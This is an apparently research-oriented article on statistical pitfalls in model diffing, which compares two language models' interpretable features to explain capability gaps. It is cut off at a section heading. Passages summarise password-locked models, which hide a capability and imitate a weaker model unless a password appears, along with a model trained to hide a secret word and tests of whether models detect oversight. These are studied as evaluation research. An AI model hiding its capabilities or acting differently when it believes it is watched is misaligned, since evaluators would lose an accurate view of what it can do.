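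The chance of seeing a rare behaviour at all is easy to calculate. If it appears on a share p of requests, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 3.4%, 20 prompts give a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and 100 prompts give 97%. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 requests, 1,000 prompts give only a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small test and still produce dangerous answers over billions of requests. They estimate a separate probability for each prompt in a sample, then use the highest ones to forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The separate probabilities matter because p is only an average. A p of 0.001 could come from one prompt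 in 1,000 that produces the behaviour every time, and a researcher who can write more prompts like that one doesn't need a huge sample.

One occurrence is also far from enough to put a feature on the list. Suppose a feature's mean activity is one standard deviation higher in the stronger model on suitable prompts, and equal in the two models on all others. If 57 prompts in 1,000 are suitable, Cohen's d over the whole set is about 0.057. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, the mixed set would need about (1/0.057)² ≈ 300 times as many prompts as a set of only suitable ones to detect the feature equally clearly.

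### What targeted prompts miss

Targeted prompts gain this sensitivity by covering only the targeted behavior. In both organisms, the ordinary requests revealed a tendency to make up facts, which nobody had planted. In the Qwen model, the hypothesis describing this tendency had a frequency of 39.1% and an accuracy of 71.3%. Someone who asked only for investment advice, and checked only whether it was risky, could easily have missed the tendency.

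A targeted prompt set can also make a feature look more specific than it is. If every prompt is an algebra problem, features for solving equations, mathematical text and textbook prose may all be active on every prompt, with no way to tell them apart using that set. With a crosscoder, if the stronger model has an exclusive feature for textbook prose, any algebra problem written in that style will put that feature on the list.

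### Text in studies of reasoning

Studies of reasoning models have mostly used text that contains a lot of reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models of three sizes with distilled versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked answers from its reasoning model R1. They trained their crosscoders on 200 million tokens each of general text and R1's reasoning. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, often active near the word "wait", and one for verifying a computation. They concluded that distilled models have reasoning features of their own.

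Some of the features most specific to the base models were also active on reasoning. Baek and Tegmark think these only mark the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base models correct themselves more often. They also removed groups of features that were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However". This made the distilled models less likely to produce these words but hardly changed the base models. But they removed only features with longer decoder vectors in the distilled model, so the removal was bound to take more away from that model. The test also measured how likely the models were to produce certain words rather than how many problems they solved.

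Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) used narrower text in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They cut off passages of a distilled Llama model's reasoning just before the word "wait", then estimated how much each of 32,768 crosscoder features affected the probability that "wait" would come next. They kept the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. In one example problem, steering with some of these features made the model restart from an earlier step, express uncertainty or finish its answer.

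To measure the effect on accuracy, Troitskii and colleagues steered with four of the features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. The model solved 81 problems without steering and 84, 81, 79 and 61 with it. These features clearly affect how the model reasons, but adding them did not convincingly improve its accuracy. Testing whether the model needs them would require removing them.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object to finding reasoning features through particular words. They trained two versions of the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's worked answers (supervised fine-tuning), while the other received rewards for correct final answers (reinforcement learning). They then trained a crosscoder on all three models, with the same mix of text as Baek and Tegmark,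 and gave each feature a score for each model:

score for model i = ‖d_i‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_supervised‖ + ‖d_reinforcement‖)

The norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A fully shared feature scores one third for each model, and a feature exclusive to one model scores 1 for that model. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with high scores for the supervised version. Reinforcement learning produced few such features for its own version and mostly changed how strongly the model used shared features.

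Shi and colleagues used five question sets on science, medicine and common sense to find features behind the wider gains from reinforcement learning. They kept only the questions that the base model failed and the reinforcement-learning version solved, then selected features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning version on all five sets. This left 50 features for one Qwen model and 16 for another. The procedure would exclude a feature for medical vocabulary, but it might keep one for choosing among listed options, because all five sets are multiple-choice.

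Removing the selected features made the reinforcement-learning versions fail between 14% and 46% of the questions they had solved. Amplifying them in the base models corrected between 12% and 56% of the failures. But the base models had failed all of these questions, so amplification could only raise their scores. A change that made a model switch to another option at random would correct about a third of its failures on four-option questions. Amplifying the same number of random features would show how much of the improvement comes from such switching.

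### Starting from broad text

Another approach is to search broad text for places where one model does better, without deciding in advance what to look for. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, did this with about 80 million words from web pages, code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia. For each word, they recorded the probability that each of two models gave it based on the preceding text. They appended these two probabilities to a 768-number vector that represents the word in context, produced by another model, Longformer. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 features on the combined vectors, giving the two probabilities extra weight so that the other numbers didn't outweigh them. Each resulting feature groups words that are used in similar ways and on which the two models differ similarly.

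For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig looked at up to 50 of the words on which it was most active. They kept the feature if the median difference between the two models' probabilities was above 0.1, or if the median difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities was above 1, a ratio of about 2.7. They included the logarithm for rare words. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.03, the probabilities differ by only 0.02, but their logarithms differ by 1.1. They used medians because a test based on means had kept features on which neither model was consistently better.

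Most of the features concern layout, punctuation and turns of phrase. The larger Llama 2 model was better at bibliographic entries and dialect spellings, for example, and the smaller one at tabs in narrative text. The chat version of the smaller model predicted the text less well overall than its base version, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features in that comparison, including one for "were" in phrases like "if you were". Some of the differences also appear in text the models write. In 500 samples from each of two 13-billion-parameter models, six of eight predicted differences in how often a string appears were statistically significant.

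Starting from broad text has an advantage here, because hardly anyone would have written a test for most of these differences. But few people care whether a model can predict a tab correctly, and skill at algebra would show up only in how well the model predicts individual words in whatever algebra the corpus contains. The features also describe text, not the internals of the two models. Tjuatja and Neubig present their method as a way to generate hypotheses, which a researcher could then test with targeted prompts.

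Broad text works better when the researcher can also use the models' activations. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) had base and fine-tuned models answer 100,000 general prompts each, then ran both models on every answer. They trained a crosscoder with an extra loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. In ten model organisms, including one trained to hide a secret word, they found features that changed the planted behaviour when steered. They normally included the organism's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, but report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

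General prompts can therefore reveal a narrow change, and Kempf and colleagues suspect that access to internals would have exposed the gender assumption too. But the organisms are an easier case because each had learned one narrow behaviour, which left little else for the crosscoder to find. Two general-purpose models differ in so many ways that a gap in algebra ability could easily be missed.

### Ability and its expression

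A reliable gap in scores between two models may not reflect a gap in ability, because the weaker model may have the ability and fail to use it. The scores that Shi and colleagues report include a likely case. Qwen3-4B-Base got 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give on a test with five options per question. An older and larger Qwen base model got 77.6%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone, the smaller model reached 50.5%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that much common sense. It seems more likely that it already knew many of the answers and the training made it better at selecting them. Shi and colleagues also conclude from their steering results that the base model does not lack the necessary knowledge.

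*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words into English, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not.

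They then built models that have capabilities but don't normally show them. A password-locked model learns to give good answers when a password is in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it isn't. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know about the password compares a model whose algebra is locked in this way with an unlocked copy. The unlocked copy solves far more problems, and its algebra features are probably more active. Her list of differing features would look the same as if the locked model had never learned algebra. If she then ran the locked model with the password, much of the difference might disappear, even though its weights had not changed.

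She can test for this by trying to elicit the weaker model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while a multiple-choice test required a few hundred. If a handful of demonstrations closes the gap in algebra scores, the weaker model very probably had the ability already. If the gap remains, the result is less informative, because an untried prompt might still bring the ability out.

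Evidence from real reasoning models suggests the answer depends on how the stronger model was trained. Venhoff and colleagues found that steering closed most of the gap only for models trained by reinforcement learning. For those models, they steered at just 5% to 12% of tokens and used at most 15 learned directions. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning adds few exclusive features while supervised fine-tuning adds many. The agreement is encouraging because the methods are quite different. A capability set used on a model trained by reinforcement learning may therefore mostly pick out features that the base model also has but uses at the wrong moments or too rarely.

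### Adding matched control prompts

Researchers can keep the sensitivity of capability prompts and still test whether a feature is specific to the capability by adding control prompts. These match the capability prompts in topic and form, but both models score about equally on them. For example, if the capability prompts ask the model to solve an equation in numbered steps, the control prompts could ask it to rewrite the same equation with a different letter for the unknown, also in numbered steps. Both sets then contain the same equations and call for a similar layout, but only the capability prompts require algebra.

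For each feature, she computes the gap between the stronger model B and the weaker model A on both sets and subtracts:

D = (f_B − f_A on capability prompts) − (f_B − f_A on control prompts)

Here f is the share of a model's answers on which the feature is active. Suppose she uses 200 prompts of each kind and gets these invented results:

| Feature | Prompts | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
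| Typeset equations | Capability | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Typeset equations | Control | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Checking a result | Capability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Checking a result | Control | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The checking feature is the better candidate because its D is 0.17, while the equation feature's is only 0.01. The equation feature has the larger gap on the capability prompts and would rank higher on those alone. But its gap is almost as large on prompts that don't require solving anything, so Model B seems simply to typeset more equations.

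If the answers are independent, the standard error of D for the checking feature is about 0.05, so its D of 0.17 is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. That would be strong evidence for a single feature chosen in advance, but a result for a feature picked from a whole dictionary still needs to be replicated on new prompts.

The subtraction can also miss features that matter and pick out features that don't. If model B checks its results on every task, the checking feature will have a similar gap on both sets and D will be near zero, even if checking is why model B gets the algebra right. D could also be large just because solving an equation is harder than renaming its unknown, since model B may check more on any hard task, whether or not checking helps. A second control set, of algebra problems that both models fail, would help separate difficulty from success. If the gap in checking is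 just as large on those problems, the feature probably reflects how model B responds to difficulty.

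## Choosing prompts by their results

A researcher can take capability prompts from an existing benchmark instead of writing them. She runs both models on it and keeps the questions that the stronger model B got right and the weaker model A got wrong. B has scored 100% on the resulting set and A has scored 0%, but these scores make the set look better than it is, because the rule also keeps questions where B was lucky or A was unlucky.

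### One run per question

Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so a model has a certain probability of solving a question. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. On 900 of them, both models succeed half the time. On the other 100, B succeeds 90% of the time and A succeeds 10% of the time. If the researcher runs each model once, she can expect to keep:

- 900 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 225 questions on which the models are equally good
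- 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 questions on which B is better

Almost three quarters of the 306 questions are there by chance. If she runs both models on them again, B should solve about 225 × 0.5 + 81 × 0.9 ≈ 185, and A about 225 × 0.5 + 81 × 0.1 ≈ 121. The gap falls from 100 percentage points to about 21, although neither model has changed. This is regression to the mean. Measurements picked for being extreme are usually less extreme when repeated, because the luck doesn't repeat.

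The selection still helped, raising the share of useful questions from 10% to 26%. But if a feature differs only on the useful questions, its average difference over the whole set will be about a quarter of its difference on those questions.

Repeated runs remove most of the chance questions. If the researcher keeps a question only when B succeeds in all five runs and A fails in all five, she can expect to keep 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 useful questions and 900 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 chance question. But this rule discards the other 65 useful questions. A looser rule, with at least four successes for B and at most one for A, keeps about 84 useful questions and 32 chance ones.

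Questions with uncertain outcomes are common on some real benchmarks. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how answers change between versions of commercial models, screened 11 benchmarks by running three models ten times on 30 questions from each. It chose only benchmarks where, for at least 35% of the questions, at least one model succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. The study needed such questions because they leave room for results to change, but luck decides whether a model gets many of them right in a single run. The study excluded the screening runs from its main analysis so that the luck in those runs couldn't carry over into the results.

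Repeating a prompt helps much less at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next token, because five successes may be the same answer five times. In the three cases reported in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording the prompts changed results about 11, 16 and 58 times as much as rerunning them. At temperature zero, a researcher would learn more from five wordings of each question than from five runs of one wording.

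The same problem arose when researchers built a second version of ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test set. They matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agreed that an image showed the object in its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that measurements of this share are never exact, so matching on them biased the new set.

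### Disagreement between equally good models

Two models with the same overall score will usually have solved different questions, even without randomness in their answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

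These figures count any two different answers, including two different wrong ones, so they are upper limits on how often exactly one model is right. If models A and B have equal accuracy, the number of questions only A solves must equal the number only B solves. At 16% disagreement, each number could be up to about 960 on MMLU-Pro. A researcher could therefore collect hundreds of prompts that B solves and A fails even if the two models have the same score.

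Yang and Wang argue that the disagreements reflect systematic differences between models, because the prompts were fixed and the decoding had no randomness. This rules out luck in sampling the tokens, but a disagreement could still be an accident of wording, since a model might answer a question correctly in one phrasing and fail it in another.

Counting the questions that A solves and B fails gives a quick check. In the invented benchmark, there would be 225 + 1 = 226 of these, compared with 306 that B solves and A fails. The difference of 80 matches the true gap of 8 points over 1,000 questions. From these two counts, the researcher could tell that most of her set comes from luck, or from strengths that cancel out between the models.

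### Models that write the questions

A language model can also write questions to distinguish the two models. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill. An "asker" model poses four mathematics questions to two solver models, reads summaries of their answers, and then writes a final question. Each solver answers the final question once, at a temperature of 0.7. Another model solves it three times to provide a reference answer, and the asker succeeds if exactly one solver's answer matches the reference.

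Pratt and colleagues gave each asker ten sessions with each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers. The best asker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions. When it wrote questions without probing the solvers first, only 16.3% of the outcomes were splits, and most of those came from pairs that included one of the weakest solvers.

In one session, a small Mistral model miscounted the eight-letter strings of A, B and C that never contain "AB", while a larger Qwen model counted them correctly. Gemini's final question was almost the same problem, with an alphabet of four letters and strings of length six, and again only one of the two models solved it. Reusing a problem that worked is a sensible way to target a known weakness, but a prompt set built this way for a single pair of models might consist largely of string-counting problems. A researcher could then mistake letter and string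 features for the missing skill.

A split can also happen by luck. Pratt and colleagues mention that an asker could cheat by asking for the result of a coin toss, and they reject any question on which the three reference answers disagree. But a question with one definite answer that both solvers get right half the time would pass this check and, by chance, split the solvers in half of all sessions.

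Pratt and colleagues do have evidence that most splits were not of this kind. With Gemini as the asker, the weaker solver answered correctly in only 75 of 853 splits, or 8.8%. This figure is lower than it should be because they identified the weaker solver by its results on the same ten questions. If two equal solvers split four questions at random, the one with fewer wins would win 1.25 of them on average, or 31% rather than 50%. But 8.8% is still well below 31%, so most of the splits probably reflect real differences between the solvers.

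Filtering questions by success can make a model look better at its own questions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models write short programs as questions for each other, and the correct answer is the program's output. The prompt rewards models for questions that they can answer and their rivals can't. Gould and colleagues estimated each model's chance of success on each question from repeated samples, then kept only the questions that the model that wrote them answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Five models had questions left. Relative to their rivals, four of them did best on their own questions, and the fifth came close to doing so.

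Gould and colleagues conclude that all the models can write questions that favour themselves. The repeated samples make luck an unlikely explanation, but the filter could produce much of the pattern even if the models wrote questions without regard to their own strengths. Questions vary in which models they suit, and the filter removes those that don't suit the writer. One could test this by filtering each model's questions by another model's success instead of the writer's. If that other model then does best, the filter is responsible.

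### What comes with a right answer

Choosing questions that one model solved and the other failed also selects for whatever tends to accompany right answers. Suppose models A and B are identical copies, and a researcher keeps the questions that B solved and A failed. If she compares the features in those same answers, she is comparing right answers with wrong ones. Features for a confident final statement, or for a calculation that comes out in round numbers, may well be more active in B's answers, even though the models are identical. The difference should disappear if she generates new answers to the same questions.

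Fresh answers don't help when the models' grades also depend on something other than ability, and the models differ in it. To get credit, a model has to solve the problem, finish its answer within the token limit, and put the result where the grading program can find it. Suppose both models solve 70% of the problems. Model B nearly always finishes and formats its answer correctly, while A finishes 80% of the time and uses the right format 90% of the time. If these events are independent, A gets credit for 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50% of the problems. It solves about another 20% but gets no credit for them because its answer is unfinished or in the wrong format. So about 40% of A's failures in the selected set are not failures of algebra.

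The *ASK-E* graders show how this can happen. They take the answer from a LaTeX box or, if there isn't one, use the last word of the response. Answers that reach the 6,000-token limit usually count as wrong. Pratt and colleagues argue that a model that often runs out of tokens on a question probably can't solve it. This rule is reasonable for measuring performance under a token limit, but it causes trouble for finding algebra features, because features for boxes and closing summaries will be active in B's answers but not in A's truncated ones.

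*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* recommends reporting the kinds of failure alongside the accuracy. A researcher choosing prompts could likewise sort A's failures into wrong answers, answers the grader couldn't read, and unfinished attempts. If she wants to study algebra, she should keep only the questions where A finished and got the mathematics wrong.

### Testing thousands of features

After choosing the prompts, the researcher tests every feature in the dictionary for a difference between the models. For each feature, she computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models didn't differ. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features and she keeps those with p below 0.01. If the tests are calibrated, p falls below 0.01 in 1% of cases with no real difference, so two identical models would still give her about 16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 164 features, which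 she could mistake for a rich finding if their labels seemed sensible.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false features below 5%, each p-value must be below 0.05/16,384 ≈ 0.000003, which requires a difference at least about 4.7 standard errors from zero. The checking feature in the earlier example with control prompts had a difference of 3.5 standard errors, which about eight features out of 16,384 would reach by chance.

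The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the share of false features on the list instead of trying to exclude them all. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m,

where q is the share of false features she will accept. She then keeps the first k features. With q = 0.05, a list of 20 features requires the twentieth p-value to be no larger than 20 × 0.05/16,384 ≈ 0.00006. By chance, about one feature in 16,384 would have a p-value that small, and one in 20 is 5%.

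Both corrections assume calibrated tests, and counting tokens as separate observations can easily violate that assumption. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the same mistake with repeated measurements on one animal or person. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36%.

The effect can be large. Suppose each answer has 400 tokens and the correlation between a feature's activity at any two tokens in the same answer is just 0.05. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 399 × 0.05 ≈ 21 times what it would be with independent tokens, so the true standard error is about 4.6 times the calculated one. At a nominal threshold of p below 0.01, about 57% of features with no real difference would pass. If none of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 really differed, about 9,400 would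 pass instead of 164. Pooling each answer into one number, as in the procedures described earlier, avoids this problem.

Repeated runs of the same question raise the same problem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that one public index runs a 30-question mathematics test ten times. Treating the 300 answers as independent results makes the p-values unreliable, because the answers come from only 30 questions. The paper's remedy is to average the runs of each question before computing p-values.

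Correcting for multiple tests only guards against differences that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p below 0.05. According to the paper, a correction should remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the same activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment with some success, probably because even random weights pass on information about which words are in the text. The paper notes that such effects can be large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. Likewise, two language models with different writing styles do differ on many features, and with enough prompts those differences will remain significant after any correction.

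### Choosing and testing on the same data

If the researcher picks the 20 features with the largest differences and then reports the sizes of those differences on the same prompts, her figures will tend to be too large. Chance alone can give the top features in a large dictionary a high Cohen's d, as the earlier example with two identical models showed.

Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis or "double dipping", and they argued about it for a long time. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. This usually happens when researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. They checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. Another 20 didn't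 give enough detail to tell. They did not conclude that all the main claims were wrong, since some distortions would be small and some claims didn't depend on the distorted results.

One of their demonstrations resembles what happens with a feature list. People looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all of the data to select small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, whose activity differed between conditions. They split the data only after this selection, using half to train a classifier and half to test it. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

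They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Once they selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%. So the selection had exaggerated a real result for the kind of object and produced the entire result for the task.

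Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They compared A with D, corrected properly for multiple tests, and found the right region. But at the region's edge, this comparison tended to select voxels where noise had raised the activity in A. When they then compared A with B in the same data, they found a difference at p below 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the five or so expected by chance.

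Their main remedy is to use separate data for selection and testing. In a model comparison, the researcher would use one set of prompts to discover features and another to confirm them, as Kempf and colleagues did with their held-out prompts. This leaves less data for each step but makes the second test much easier to pass. With 20 features left to test, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or about 3 standard errors instead of 4.7. The researcher can also rotate the data, using each part in turn for confirmation, but must then select the features again each time.

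If the researcher selects the 306 questions by their results and then divides them at random, both halves will have about the same proportion of chance questions and unfinished answers. A feature that reflects unfinished answers will appear in the discovery half and pass the test in the confirmation half. She should instead divide the benchmark before running either model, choose questions by their results only in the discovery part, and use the whole confirmation part. The differences in the confirmation part will be smaller, because it includes questions on which the models are equally good, but the selection can't have produced those differences.

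Trying several prompt sets and reporting the one with the largest gap is also circular. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated a choice between two nearly equal candidates and found that, in the worst case, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time. That error is modest with two candidates, but a researcher who tries ten prompt sets, three pooling rules and four layers is choosing among 120 combinations.

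### Expecting a particular difference

Non-statistical choices can also bias the results towards what the researcher expects. Someone who thinks model B reasons better may ask a labelling model to sort features into "planning", "verification", "algebra" and "other". A feature that responds to numbered lists could easily end up under "planning", because there is no category for layout. The count of reasoning features depends partly on the categories.

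Labels can be biased in the same way. If the labelling model is told that a feature came from a search for reasoning differences, it may describe the word "so" as a marker of logical inference. Even without this hint, a feature for almost anything in passages from algebra prompts can get a mathematical label, because most of those passages are about algebra.

Blind labelling is an easy safeguard. The labeller sees the passages but not which model, prompt set or hypothesis they belong to. The researcher also mixes in random features that are active on the same prompts, and features that are more active in the weaker model. If the labeller called 12 of the 20 top features "reasoning", but also 10 of 20 random ones, the result would reflect the prompts more than the models. Random features from the whole dictionary would be a weaker comparison, because most of them have nothing to do with mathematics.

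Preregistration means writing down the analysis before seeing the data. Psychologists adopted it after many of their published results failed to replicate. For a model comparison, the plan would name the prompts, the layer, the pooling rule, the score and its threshold, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how even well-intentioned researchers can alternate between looking at the data and testing it for months, until they no longer know which came first. A written plan also makes it obvious when someone changes the comparison after a null result, as happened in one study of two Gemma models.

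A fixed plan need not stop researchers from finding the unexpected differences that model diffing is meant to find. A researcher can explore the discovery prompts freely, then write the plan before she opens the confirmation prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands, as long as the work is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Comparing two models with no capability gap

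Each method above addresses one source of false features. To see how many false features remain after all of them are applied, a researcher could run the whole procedure on a null pair, which is two models with no intended difference in capability. Any features it reports as different between these models can't be due to the capability she is studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar test for a single model, which compares findings from the trained network with those from a randomised version of it.

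The choice of null pair determines which sources of false features the count includes:

- One model that answers every prompt twice shows the effect of randomness in the answers.
- Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds also include accidental differences from training.
- Two models from different companies with similar scores also include differences in style and format, but they may have real strengths on different questions.

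The researcher has to repeat every step on the null pair, including the choice of prompts. If she originally kept questions that B solved and A failed, she should keep questions that one null model solved and the other failed. Otherwise the null pair won't show the effects of selecting on success. If she used a crosscoder, she needs to train a new one on the null pair, but an SAE from a shared base model may work for both comparisons.

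Suppose 400 features pass the threshold for the real pair and 260 pass for the null pair. About 65% of the 400 could then have passed without any capability gap, though she can't tell from the count which ones. If she raises the threshold until only five features pass for the null pair, and 60 still pass for the real pair, she would expect roughly five of the 60 to be false positives, provided the null pair is a fair match.

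One null pair gives only a rough estimate, since the count could vary a lot from pair to pair because features tend to rise and fall together. With 20 independent null comparisons, a real count above all of them would have a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Training 20 pairs of large models takes a lot of compute. Neighbouring checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved a short time apart during training, provide nearly equal models with less compute.

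Checkpoints are also useful for testing the prompt set before examining any features. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much benchmark scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. The noisiest benchmark was also the largest, a set of 33,000 questions written by language models, while 300 questions from ARC-Easy, an older science test, gave steadier scores. If neighbouring checkpoints often score differently on a set of capability prompts, a single difference in score between models A and B is weak evidence that they differ in ability, however large the set is.

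## The format of the prompt

A prompt that poses an algebra problem usually contains more than the problem. It may also include markers that open and close the user's turn, an instruction, a label such as "Question:", lettered options, worked examples and a cue such as "Answer:". The model processes all of this as tokens, and a feature can respond to the layout as easily as to the algebra. Testing the procedure on a null pair won't reveal this problem if both models in the pair are equally familiar with the format.

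### How layout reaches the features

Layout tokens have their own activations, so a feature for labels that end in a colon will be active on "Answer:". Layout tokens also affect the activations of later tokens, because a language model computes each activation partly from the earlier text. Leaving layout tokens out of the pooling therefore doesn't remove their effect on the activations for the words of the problem.

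Worked examples add to the effect by repeating the layout. If five solved problems come before the target problem, and all six are equally long, five sixths of the tokens belong to the examples. Mean pooling over the whole prompt then mostly measures how the model processes the examples.

Token position also matters. Many studies read only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. In plain text that token might be the colon of "Answer:", while in a chat prompt it belongs to the marker that opens the model's turn. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used SAE features to predict whether two Gemma 3 models would get multiple-choice questions wrong. They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Features at the last prompt token averaged 0.715, those in the answer options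 0.662, and those in the question 0.569. A list of "error features" from the same models and questions would therefore depend on which position the researcher read.

Much of the difference between a chat model and its base model appears at the turn markers. In one Gemma comparison, 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these markers. Minder and colleagues repeated the earlier prediction test, but instead of adding features, they replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at the markers only. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of their top features did.

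These features may do more than detect punctuation. Minder and colleagues cite other research in which chat models gather information about the user's message at the markers, including information they use to refuse harmful requests. A feature that is active on a marker may therefore reflect the layout or the request, and its position alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why the problem is worse with two models

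When a researcher compares algebra prompts with history prompts in a single model, much of the effect of their shared format cancels. In a comparison between two models, that effect cancels only if both models process the format in the same way. A base model was trained on few or no conversations that use its chat version's turn markers, while the chat version was trained on those markers throughout fine-tuning.

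Suppose model A is a base model and model B is its chat version. The researcher gives both the same algebra problems, once as plain text and once in the chat template. In this invented example, a feature is active on the following shares of problems:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (base) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Model B (chat) | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.30 |

If she tested only with the template, she would see a gap of 0.30 and put the feature near the top of her list. But the algebra is the same in both columns, so 0.28 of that gap comes from the combination of template and model, which statisticians call an interaction. Comparing the models on the same text doesn't rule out an interaction, since both models received identical text here. Giving each model its most familiar format doesn't solve the problem either, because the gap would then be 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32,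 and both the model and the format would differ.

The gap that matters is the average across formats, which is (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16 here. She should also report the separate gaps, because a feature with gaps of 0.15 and 0.17 would have the same average but be a much better candidate. The average also depends on which formats she includes. Three more plain layouts, each with a gap of 0.02, would reduce it to 0.076.

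She also needs the models' scores in each format. If model B solves 25 percentage points more problems than model A both with and without the template, a feature whose gap nearly disappears in plain text can't explain much of B's lead in plain text. If B's lead disappears in plain text too, the feature might still explain why B does better with the template.

### How far scores move

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on small changes to a prompt's format. They varied separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering (for example, "(A)" or "[A]") without changing the meaning. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten formats and took the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76.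 Adding worked examples or using a larger or instruction-tuned model did not remove the effect.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the trailing model led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A researcher who measures a capability gap in a single format could therefore be wrong about which model is stronger before she looks at any features. Sclar and colleagues also found that accuracy varied more when a model's internal representations made the formats easier to tell apart.

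Those models are now old, but harmless changes to the prompt still affect newer open models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from families such as Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 could tell that their developer was overseeing them. Neutrally paraphrasing the questions significantly lowered accuracy for 13 of 36 models and raised it for others. In a related test, adding a line that said the model was being tested made 21 of 35 models worse at telling test conversations from real ones and 14 better. These results show that the effect of format still depends on the model in systems much newer than Llama 2, although the changes affected wording as well as layout. The results may not extend to the largest commercial models, because none of the models tested has more than 32 billion parameters.

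### Features that follow the layout

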